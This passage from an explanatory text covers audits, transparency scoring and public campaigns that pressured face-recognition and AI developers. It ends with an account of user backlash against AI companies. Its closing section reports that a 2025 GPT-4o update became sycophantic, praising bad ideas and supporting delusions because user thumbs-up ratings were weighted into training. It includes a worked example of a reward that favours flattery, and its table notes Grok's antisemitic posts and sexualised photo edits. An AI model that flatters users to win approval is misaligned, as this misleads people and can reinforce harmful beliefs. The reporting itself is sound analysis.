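The companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and stressed the importance of varied training data. Megvii said little, at least in English.

Some of the improvement might have come without the audit. Sixty-six days is a short time to gather data, train a model and release it, so IBM may already have been working on an update. The biggest fall in percentage points was likely to be among darker-skinned women, because lighter-skinned men had almost no errors left to remove, so a proportional comparison is more informative. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, so they contributed about 7.4 points of IBM's 12.1% overall error in 2017 and 3.6 points of its 4.4% in 2018. Everyone else's contribution fell from about 4.7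 points to 0.8. IBM had halved the error rate for darker-skinned women while cutting errors for everyone else by more than four-fifths, which looks more like a general improvement to the product than a fix aimed at the group that had drawn the headlines.

A company could also have tuned its software to the benchmark. Buolamwini and her colleagues had not given the photographs to anyone, but their paper explained how to collect them from the parliaments' websites, and IBM had rebuilt the test. A second test, on photographs of parliamentarians from other countries, would have shown whether the improvement carried over to new faces. Raji and Buolamwini recommended such a test but did not run one.

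The auditors had their own ties to the outcome. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades* came out, and Buolamwini was measuring the effect of her own audit. Neither fact changes the error rates, which others could check using the published method.

The audit very likely led IBM and Microsoft to give the problem higher priority. It is impossible to tell from these data how much of the 17.7 to 30.4 points the audit accounts for.

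### Amazon disputes its score

Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, replied in January 2019, the day after the second audit became public. Its post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, calls the audit misleading for several reasons.

The first objection is that the researchers had used an outdated version. Amazon had indeed released major improvements in November 2018, but the audit took place in August, when customers were using the older version too. Because academic publishing is slow, a company can nearly always make this objection, but an auditor can weaken it by repeating the test shortly before publication.

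Amazon also pointed out that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognizing who the person is, which is what police want the software for. This does limit what the audit could prove, since a product might be poor at one task and good at the other. For the same reason, the improvements IBM, Microsoft and Megvii made to their gender classifiers did not guarantee better recognition. Later in 2019, however, the National Institute of Standards and Technology found large racial disparities in recognition software too.

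The hardest objection to settle was that the auditors had counted every answer, regardless of the software's confidence score. Amazon told police to rely only on matches with at least 99% confidence. Such a cutoff can change a result greatly. When IBM rebuilt the Gender Shades test and counted only answers above 99% confidence, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

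Suppose a product classifies 100 faces. It gives high-confidence answers for 60, of which 2 are wrong, and low-confidence answers for the other 40, of which 15 are wrong. Its error rate is 17% if every answer counts and about 3% if only the high-confidence ones do. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is useful to a customer who discards uncertain answers and the higher one to a customer who doesn't. An audit should report both, along with the share of each group that falls below the confidence threshold. If most of the discarded faces belong to darker-skinned women, the product is still failing them even though its error rate on high-confidence answers is low.

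In a test of its own, Amazon ran gender classification on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. A gap of 20 points would have been obvious in a sample that size, so either the November version was much better or the photographs were much easier to classify. Outsiders can't tell which, because AWS published no error rates or confidence threshold for this test. AWS also grouped people by ethnicity, which can hide differences between lighter- and darker-skinned people within a group.

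In a separate recognition test, Amazon compared portraits from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and got no false matches at 99% confidence. A strict threshold makes false matches rare but also causes the software to miss more true ones, and the post doesn't include the number it missed.

### From better software to no sales

The companies' fixes also caused problems. To make its software work on more kinds of faces, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under licenses allowing reuse. These people could not have known that they were agreeing to help train face recognition. More accurate software can also be more useful for surveillance, so some critics did not consider a smaller disparity a success.

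In June 2020, during protests in the United States over racism and policing, all three American technology giants covered by the two audits restricted their sales. IBM shut down its face-recognition product and left the market. Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and in 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress regulated the technology. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guess a person's gender and age, including the one it had repaired after the first audit.

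The audits were not the main reason for these decisions, which came more than two years after Gender Shades and within days of huge protests. But people with more power than the auditors used the audits as evidence. Shareholders cited Gender Shades when they asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies, and civil rights groups used it in their campaigns against police use of face recognition.

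### Scoring companies for secrecy

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which closed-box testing can't reveal. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which people build other products, such as chatbots. The index has 100 yes-or-no questions about a company's main model, and the company gets one point for each satisfactory disclosure. The questions cover the data and computing power that went into the model, its abilities and risks, and what happens after release. One question is whether the company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith testers.

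The table draws on Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 | 41 | 95 |

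*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions as the first edition, so easier questions do not explain the 21-point rise in scores. The main change was that the researchers asked companies to fill in a report. Companies used these reports to make information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 questions each. Several revealed how much computing power they had used for training. Disclosure did improve, but we can infer little from this about whether companies had become more open without being asked.

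The 2023 average may also have been a little low, because a company can easily lose a point for information it publishes in an obscure place. In the 2025 edition, an AI agent searched for information on the six companies that had sent no report. It found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, and missed material that they had found on eight.

### How much of the 2025 fall is real

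The index's average score fell from 58 to 41 in a year and a half, mostly because the set of companies changed rather than because the industry became much more secretive. The 2025 edition gave low scores to four companies it had not scored before: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and Midjourney and xAI (14 each). Several companies from 2024 were no longer in the index. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 5 or 6 points, to 49.

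The test changed between editions even for these nine companies. The researchers kept only nine of the original questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and altered the rest. They also made scoring stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A stricter index is more useful for comparing companies, but the change makes scores harder to compare over time.

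Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. Reasons for declining varied, and one company said its team was too busy. The researchers wrote the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024.

Some companies clearly did become less open. OpenAI named its computing supplier in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the behaviors it had tried to prevent, but no such report for Llama 4. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Mistral's fell from 55 to 18, partly because its main model was no longer one that anyone could download. These cases are stronger evidence of a decline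 than the change in the average score.

Two companies' scores rose, however. Writer, which makes AI tools for businesses, went from 56 to 72, and IBM went from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history. IBM was the only company to reveal its sources of licensed data, and one of two to say what its model had cost to build. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about it, since companies under similar pressures scored so differently.

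Scores like these can also reward companies for filling in the form well. The researchers gave companies an example answer for each question, and Wan and colleagues note that almost all of IBM's answers copied the format. After companies saw their first scores in 2025, they corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 questions, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points. A company can also earn a point without revealing a fact if it names another firm as the one holding the information. IBM's disclosures are still real, but a company that puts a team on the task will score higher than an equally open one that doesn't.

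### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing safety report

In 2025, critics put more direct pressure on Google over documentation. On March 25, Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Critics said that Google was breaking promises to governments to report on the safety of its major models. Google answered that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model was generally available.

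Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. This was earlier than its explanation had implied, so the criticism may have led Google to publish sooner. Outside experts complained that the card contained too little information to judge the model's risks. A much longer technical report followed in June, when the model became generally available, and included results from Google's tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. By then, people had been using the model for nearly three months.

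The transparency index scored Google's Gemini 2.5 at 41, almost exactly the average. It gave only four companies credit for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results when the model was released: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google's disclosures on risk earned one point out of five. Google's score had changed very little since 2023, so the index had done little to improve the company's disclosures on risk.

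Google acknowledged it did not disclose information on 30 of the 100 questions, and often explained why. It said that details of the training data could help people poison future data, and that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets or help attackers reconstruct the model. It also said there was no standard way to report environmental impact. Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 questions.

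Some of Google's reasons are stronger than others. A competitor might learn something from the exact size of a training run. The lack of a standard for measuring energy use is a poor reason to publish nothing, since a company can state its method along with its figure. The researchers have some evidence that companies exaggerate the danger of disclosure. Google and Anthropic both cited security as a reason for not answering other questions, yet both described how they protect their models from theft, where secrecy might seem most necessary.

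### Why one score worked better than the other

The clearest difference is how much a company loses by improving its score. When IBM, Microsoft and Megvii reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, their overall accuracy also improved, so they had a better product to sell. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, changing was probably more profitable than carrying on, even before counting the harm from bad publicity.

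Disclosure can expose a developer to expensive lawsuits. A developer that lists its sources of training data gives copyright owners evidence they can use in court, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. A developer that reports its model's risks may make it easier for an injured customer to sue. For public scoring to persuade a developer to disclose, bad publicity would have to harm it more than the risk of being sued, and a middling place in a ranking of 13 companies does very little harm.

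Companies have revealed more in response to the index when doing so was easy. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did it. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures, some for the first time and because the researchers had asked. But the average company earned only 15% of the points for describing its training data, the lowest result on any major subject in the index.

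A company's customers also affect how much it discloses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its legal risk, and may want to know where the data came from before signing a contract. IBM appeals to this concern in its advertising. People who chat with a free app have little use for such details. But selling to businesses doesn't guarantee openness, since Amazon does the same and scored 39.

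The five largest American developers in the index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but gain nothing from reaching the top. That could explain the similar scores, but so could the many other things these companies have in common. It also doesn't fit xAI, a competitor that came last and seems not to have minded.

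Gender Shades showed the public that software that almost never failed on white men failed on up to a third of darker-skinned women. The index is harder to relate to people because it averages 100 questions, and readers can't easily picture who suffers when a company's score drops from 49 to 35. The Gemini dispute was easier to follow because critics could point to one missing document and one promise. An index could likewise highlight a few specific omissions, such as a missing risk report, alongside the total score.

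The companies also differed in their power to resist. IBM could not stop anyone from submitting photographs to a product it offered to every developer. The transparency index depends much more on cooperation, particularly for questions about data and computing power. On 59% of those questions, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points in 2025. A developer that refuses to take part will probably get a low score, but it can blame the method, and the public learns nothing new about its model.

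A legal duty is likely to produce more disclosure than another ranking when companies have strong reasons to stay silent. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties due to apply from August 2026. Wan and colleagues matched several of their questions to the official template for this summary, so later editions can measure whether the law makes companies disclose information they withheld through three rounds of public scoring.

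## Campaigns to withdraw a system

The shareholders and civil rights groups who cited Gender Shades wanted Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police, and a more accurate product would not have satisfied them. Campaigns like theirs seek abandonment, an organization's decision to stop building or using a system because of its harms. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 such campaigns. By early 2024, organizations had abandoned 24 of the systems, and the other 16 were still in use.

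The 40 systems include chatbots, hiring software, welfare formulas and police surveillance tools, and some follow hand-written rules instead of learning from data. Sixteen of the campaigns took place outside the United States. For each system, the researchers read news articles, court documents, social-media posts and other public material, and made a timeline of the main events. They then compared the timelines to see what tended to happen before a system was dropped, and why some campaigns took days and others years.

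Johnson and colleagues picked their cases for variety and good documentation, and stopped adding more when new ones no longer suggested new themes, so their sample can't show that 60% of campaigns succeed. Selecting well-documented cases can inflate the success rate. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 campaigns succeed, and that 60% of the successes but only 10% of the failures leave enough of a public record to study. A researcher would find 60 successes and 90 failures, for an apparent success rate of 40% instead of the true 10%. The researchers also counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it.

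Public records don't reliably show why organizations gave up a system. Few of the organizations explained their decision, and those that did mostly cited the system's harms. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and costs sometimes mattered too.

### Six phases

Johnson and colleagues divide a campaign into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. A campaign can skip a phase or go back to an earlier one.

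Sometimes people discover a system they didn't know existed. In February 2017, the city of Pittsburgh began a trial of predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will happen. The public learned of it 20 months later, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked on the trial published a paper. In other cases, people already know about the system and discover that it does harm.

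In the diagnosis phase, critics can gather evidence by testing the system's outputs or investigating the decisions of the people who built and bought it. Students at Carnegie Mellon used a public-records request to show that Pittsburgh had not meaningfully consulted the neighborhoods under surveillance. Missouri published a formula for deciding who qualified for home care before putting it into use. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to fill in the assessment for 1,200 patients, and outside researchers found that the formula would severely cut care for a large group of residents.

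Critics then spread the findings through protests, social media or the press, and the organization usually has to answer. Many begin by denying the problem. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, had offered a chatbot called Tessa since February 2022. In May 2023, the broadcaster NPR reported that the charity was dismissing its helpline staff, who had voted to unionize, and would direct people to Tessa instead. Five days later, an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice such as counting calories, which can trigger an eating disorder. A vice-president of the charity accused her of lying, then deleted the comment after other users objected. Two days after her post, the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down.

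Johnson and colleagues write that disputes settled in private were "significantly less likely" to end in a remedy, though they give no counts or statistical test to support this. In one case handled privately, Zoom invited Colin Madland to a call after his post about its virtual backgrounds went viral. He came away believing the company was serious about fixing the problem, but the public never learned what it had promised.

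In the decision phase, the organization can repair the system, leave it alone or abandon it, or a court or legislature can force the organization to stop using it. The death phase covers what happens afterwards, including whether anyone corrects the system's past decisions.

Jordan launched its Takaful program in May 2019 with funding from the World Bank, and used an algorithm to decide which poor households would receive cash. The algorithm considers 57 factors, which officials have refused to publish. Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, began interviewing residents in October 2021. A year later, the government agency in charge told the group that the algorithm no longer set the amount of each payment, because people had complained that the amounts were "arbitrary and confusing". The algorithm still decided who was eligible. The group's June 2023 report mainly found that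 Takaful wrongly turned away people in need, a more serious fault that the change to payments had not fixed. The report received wide press coverage, but Takaful was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

### Why some systems fall within days

In 2020 the UK government canceled exams because of the pandemic, and an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results determined students' A-level grades, which universities use for admission. Students protested when they saw their results, and within about a week the authorities withdrew the grades and used teachers' assessments instead.

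Oregon's human services department used a tool that estimated the risk of child maltreatment to help staff decide which reports to investigate. In April 2022, the Associated Press reported that such tools could worsen racial disparities. Senator Ron Wyden asked the department about bias. Two weeks after the article, the department decided to drop the tool.

| System | Who was affected | Time in use before wide publicity | What followed |
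|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | People who chose to use the chatbot | 15 months | Shutdown announced in 2 days |
| UK exam grades | Students, who all received a result | None | Grades withdrawn in about a week |
| Oregon's screening tool | Families reported to the authorities | About 4 years | Decision to stop in 2 weeks |
| Takaful | Applicants for cash assistance | About 4 years | Still in use in early 2024 |

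Much of the delay in withdrawing a system can come before the public hears of a problem. Oregon acted quickly after the Associated Press published its article, but by then the tool had influenced decisions about families for about four years. A campaign that seems to win in two weeks may therefore come too late for most of the people affected.

Campaigns generally got systems withdrawn faster when people used the systems themselves than when organizations used them on people. Someone chatting with Tessa could see the bad advice and take a screenshot. A family reported to Oregon's child-welfare service might not have known that software scored the report, and could not choose a different service. Companies often withdraw unpopular consumer features quickly for similar reasons.

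A system is also harder to withdraw when more depends on it. Closing a chatbot on a charity's website disrupts little. When courts ruled against Arkansas's formula for allocating home care, officials had to find another way to assess every recipient and train people to do the assessments. Johnson and colleagues recommend that organizations plan and budget for a replacement before they adopt an algorithm. The UK could withdraw its grades so fast partly because teachers' assessments were already available.

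Public notice gives critics a chance to object before anyone is hurt, as Missouri's did. Critics also need enough access to test the system. Anyone could put questions to Tessa, but outsiders can't submit cases to a tool that only social workers use. In Spain, the interior ministry refused an audit of VioGén, which estimates the risk of further violence against women who report abuse. The nonprofit Eticas instead interviewed women whom VioGén had assessed, and concluded that it underestimated the danger to some of them.

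Press coverage often came just before a decision, as in Oregon. But journalists tend to choose stories that are already strong, and officials may have had their own doubts, so the coverage may have influenced decisions less than it appears to have.

Campaigners can also use a system's marketing against it. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords, and part of the case for it was that human leasing agents had "too much empathy" to raise rents. A tenants' campaign may find that phrase more useful than an error rate.

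The law is the last of the seven factors. An official can hardly argue with a clear ban, but existing laws often have no provisions on algorithms, so critics have to persuade a court that an old rule applies.

The 40 cases can't show how much each factor matters, because the factors tend to occur together. Tessa was a consumer product that anyone could test, little depended on it, and the criticism went viral. Takaful was embedded in government operations, and its inputs were secret. Oregon's tool is a partial exception, a government system used on people who had little control over it, which the department still dropped within two weeks of the article. Perhaps a senator's attention mattered more than the other factors, or the department could drop the tool easily because staff had always made the final decision.

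### Leaving by choice and by court order

Most of the organizations that abandoned a system did so by choice, as Twitter did with its image cropping. Voluntary withdrawal is quick and requires relatively little from critics, but it usually leaves the organization free to bring the system back. Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, had used face recognition to watch customers in more than 200 stores. It stopped in 2020 after a Reuters investigation. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission banned it from using face recognition for five years, which prevented it from quietly starting again.

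If an organization refuses to withdraw a system, critics may have to sue. Idaho used an algorithm to set individual care budgets for people with disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes. People whose budgets it cut filed a class action. The case forced the state to reveal the algorithm, which the court found arbitrary and unconstitutional. Under the settlement, people whose budgets had fallen would keep receiving the original amounts.

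The plaintiffs' lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and worked 2,000 hours, about a year's full-time work. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, that time would be worth $400,000. Few people who depend on home care could pay for such a case, so they need a legal charity or a lawyer willing to work unpaid. All the cases in the study that a court or agency ended through enforcement took considerably longer than voluntary withdrawals, often several years.

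Idaho's residents gained more than most successful campaigners do, because the settlement restored their budgets. Court-ordered compensation may reach only the people named in the case. In Arkansas, a court settlement required the state to pay $460,000 to three people whose care it had severely cut, but hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing.

Courts can also stop a system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A Dutch court ended the use of SyRI, which searched government data for signs of welfare fraud, because the system violated the right to privacy.

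Johnson and colleagues favor new laws that ban particular uses, since passing them takes much less time than arguing over old laws in court. The city council of Somerville, Massachusetts, voted 11 to 0 to ban city employees from using face recognition. Pittsburgh's council banned predictive policing in September 2020, three months after a student petition gathered about 3,600 signatures and the city announced the end of its trial. But a council can move fast only if most of its members already agree, so the speed of these bans doesn't show how long campaigners would need elsewhere. The bans in the study also covered only the use of a technology, so companies could keep developing it and sell it elsewhere.

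### What survives a victory

Johnson and colleagues found that most organizations that turned off an algorithm never went back over its past decisions. To the researchers' knowledge, employers did not reconsider job applicants rejected by software they later abandoned, and Oregon did not reopen child-welfare investigations that it had closed while using its tool. The tool might have caused harm both by sending investigators to families unnecessarily and by missing children who needed them.

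The UK's reversal of its exam grades was unusual in that the authorities had a complete list of the students, a second set of grades and a strong reason to act before university places filled up. Hiring decisions can be harder to reverse, because a rejected applicant may have found other work and the employer may have filled the post. Correcting a system's decisions also becomes harder the longer it runs before anyone objects.

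Compensation was also rare. The Dutch government paid €30,000 each to families whom an algorithm had wrongly flagged for benefits fraud. None of the organizations in the study paid for non-financial harm, such as the distress of an investigation or an insult from a chatbot.

A product can also survive a campaign, because a vendor that loses one customer still has the others. PredPol sold software that directed police to places where it predicted crime. The Los Angeles police gave it up after about nine years, and Palo Alto also ended its contract. The study counts PredPol as abandoned, although public records showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of which had never disclosed them.

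After losing Los Angeles as a customer, PredPol renamed itself Geolitica. It had called itself "The Predictive Policing Company", but its new slogan was "Data-Driven Community Policing". SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023. SoundThinking still maintained versions of the predictive software when Johnson and colleagues wrote. Because of these changes, a resident who searched city contracts for "PredPol" would have missed the software.

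Vendors have little reason to withdraw a product if only their customers pay for its failures. In the Arkansas case, the state paid the whole settlement, and interRAI, which developed the algorithm, paid nothing. Johnson and colleagues argue that vendors should share the liability. This would probably make them more careful about where they sell a product, and give them a reason to warn existing customers when a court rules against it.

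### The case for keeping a contested system

Many people who defend these systems have no financial interest in them. American police unions and conservative groups have lobbied against bans on face recognition. In Uganda, police and members of the ruling party praised cameras from the Chinese company Huawei for improving security. Police are well placed to know whether the software helps them find suspects, but a false match harms the person misidentified rather than the police.

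Campaigners can't assume that they speak for the public. In an Indian survey, 60% of respondents approved of using face recognition to identify protesters. But most respondents probably never expected to be one of those protesters, and a right to protest is of little use if it depends on the approval of people who don't protest.

Disadvantaged groups may lose out when a campaign succeeds. In New Zealand, a health agency used an algorithm to adjust surgical waiting lists, aiming to reduce the disadvantages faced by Māori, Pasifika, rural and poor patients. A political party and some clinicians petitioned against it, calling it racial discrimination. The campaign is one of the 40 in the study, and whether its success would increase fairness depends on whether one sees the algorithm as reducing disadvantage or as discriminating by race.

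Some decisions also have to be made by some rule. An American policy for allocating donated livers gave priority to the sickest patients regardless of how far away they lived. The Washington Post and The Markup reported that transplants fell and deaths rose in some poorer states as a result. There would still be too few livers without the policy, so any other rule would also leave some patients without one. Likewise, a social worker who no longer sees a risk score has to rely on personal judgment, which may be biased too. Both critics and defenders of a system should compare it with what would replace it.

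Repairing a system may be better than withdrawing it when people agree about its purpose. Epic, a medical software company, sells hospitals a tool that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it was less accurate than reported and raised many false alarms. Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and a different definition of what it should predict, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Nobody had objected to detecting sepsis, but when tenants of a Brooklyn apartment complex protested against their landlord's plan for face recognition at the entrance, they objected to the surveillance itself, so a lower error rate would not have addressed their complaint.

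### The 2026 statement on Anthropic

In November 2026, a campaign targeted a developer's conduct rather than a particular system. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized it, although the group's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described it only as having "joined" a coalition.

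The signers of the MisAnthropic Statement object that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while racing to build it first. They acknowledge that its rivals are doing the same, but single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, the organizers said that Anthropic had promoted self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

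The coalition was unusually broad. Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's bias bounty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster AI development.

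The statement began with nearly 90 signatories, according to *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) put the number at about 430 by the next evening, and the organizers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 by November 24. Anyone can apply to sign on the website, so the later growth shows that the statement spread, but the initial signatories are better evidence of what experts in different fields think.

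The statement asks the public to "reject" Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but it makes no specific demand of the company. This may be why such different people could sign it. Verdon would presumably have refused to sign a call for a pause in AI development, and many safety campaigners would have found a call for only a more honest sales pitch too weak. The lack of a specific demand also leaves Anthropic with nothing definite to concede. Nor have the signers promised to stop if the company changes course, although Baron and Diermeier's model suggests that such a promise would help.

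*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing because they wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the three charges directly. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". The argument is that a careful company at the front can push its competitors to be careful too. It deserves a serious answer, because a developer that withdrew would lose that influence while its rivals carried on. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI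 warning dogs IPO push* reports that, after Coxon's resignation, the company defended itself partly by citing its responsible scaling policy, a document on when Anthropic should add safeguards or develop its models more slowly. The organizers of the statement say Anthropic weakened this policy in February.

The statement did not stop the share sale, which raised a record sum of more than $81 billion. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each, above its original range of $70 to $78, and investors had asked for nearly seven times as many as were on offer. Anthropic set the price on the day the statement came out, and most investors had presumably placed their orders before reading it, so the demand doesn't prove that they dismissed the criticism. Anthropic had also already warned them in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

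Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by November 28. The statement is unlikely to explain much of this decline, because Anthropic's shares fell much faster than those of the boycotted companies in King's study.

Ten days is too short to judge the campaign, since Johnson and colleagues found cases that took years. The campaign would be easier to judge if its signers agreed on a demand that outsiders could verify. For instance, they could ask Anthropic to restore its commitments to pause, then check its published policy. It would be much harder to tell whether the company had stopped racing.

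## User backlash and fast reversals by AI companies

Campaigns to withdraw a system can take years, but complaints from users of consumer products sometimes succeed within days. In July 2026, Meta removed an Instagram image feature three days after launching it, following complaints about privacy.

### Complaint and departure

Users can pressure a company by complaining or by leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman called these "voice" and "exit" in 1970. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) both draw on his distinction to study protests over GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

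A company loses money directly when users leave. If a chatbot has a million subscribers paying $20 a month and 1% of them cancel, the company loses $2.4 million a year. It can see the cancellations the same day, but not whether people left because of the price, a fault or a better competitor. A complaint gives the reason, but it costs the company little unless many people see it or the company believes the person complaining might leave.

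Leaving a chatbot is hard for people who have built their work around it or confided in it for months. Wu points out that another model may be a poor substitute if users can't carry over what they have built up with the old one. Lai summarizes earlier research which found that collective protest is more likely when leaving is hard and the company decides alone. The people who complain most may therefore be the least able to leave, which makes their complaints easier to ignore.

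Users often combine public pressure with formal complaints. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes Chinese users who responded to the loss of their AI companions with boycotts, hashtags and bad app-store reviews. They also appealed to regulators and courts, arguing that the loss violated their rights as consumers. One user urged others to keep withholding support because she believed the company was monitoring how large the reaction was.

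A company can change its product faster than regulators or courts can act, because nobody has to prove first that it broke the law. If the software runs on the company's own servers, it can make the change for all users within hours, especially if it still has the previous version. Regulators and courts have to gather evidence, hear the company and apply a law. The European Commission's case against Meta over researchers' access to data, for instance, was still open more than a year after the preliminary findings.

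The table lists seven disputes in which a company gave way and one in which it refused. They were chosen for their prominence, so they don't show how often backlash succeeds.

| Date | What people objected to | Response | Time taken | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | A flattering update to GPT-4o | OpenAI restored the earlier version | 3 days | The update stayed withdrawn |
| May 2025 | Grok's political remarks in unrelated replies | xAI published its system prompts | 1 day | Grok made antisemitic posts in July |
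| August 2025 | Removal of GPT-4o | OpenAI restored it for paying users | 4 to 5 days | OpenAI retired it six months later |
| January 2026 | Grok's sexualized edits of real people's photographs | X limited such edits | About 3 weeks | Reporters could still obtain such pictures |
| February 2026 | Retirement of GPT-4o | OpenAI went ahead | | The model left ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Hidden limits on Claude's help with AI research | Anthropic made the limits visible | 1 day | The limits remained |
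| July 2026 | AI pictures based on Instagram accounts | Meta removed the feature | 3 days | Meta left open whether it would return |
| November 2026 | Terms allowing Meta to use businesses' websites for AI | Meta paused the terms | 4 days after the original start date | Meta was still consulting on them |

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as pursuing human approval single-mindedly. According to VentureBeat (2025), users, AI experts and former executives objected that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

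OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces ChatGPT's sycophancy partly to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its replies. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. The faulty update added users' clicks as a measure, which probably weakened the influence of the main measure.

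Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main measure and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and has an 80% chance. If thumbs-up ratings count for 20% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.72. If they count for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.66. With these invented figures, training favors flattery once the ratings count for more than 40%.

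Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. The update did well in private clicks but drew public complaints. Someone reading one reply may enjoy the praise, whereas people comparing replies online can see that ChatGPT praises bad ideas too.

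The speed of the withdrawal mattered because so many people were using the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number at 500 million a week, so a harmful reply that reached one user in 10,000 would reach 50,000 people. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch. Unlike restoring an old version, these measures could prevent a similar fault in a later model.

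### The return of GPT-4o

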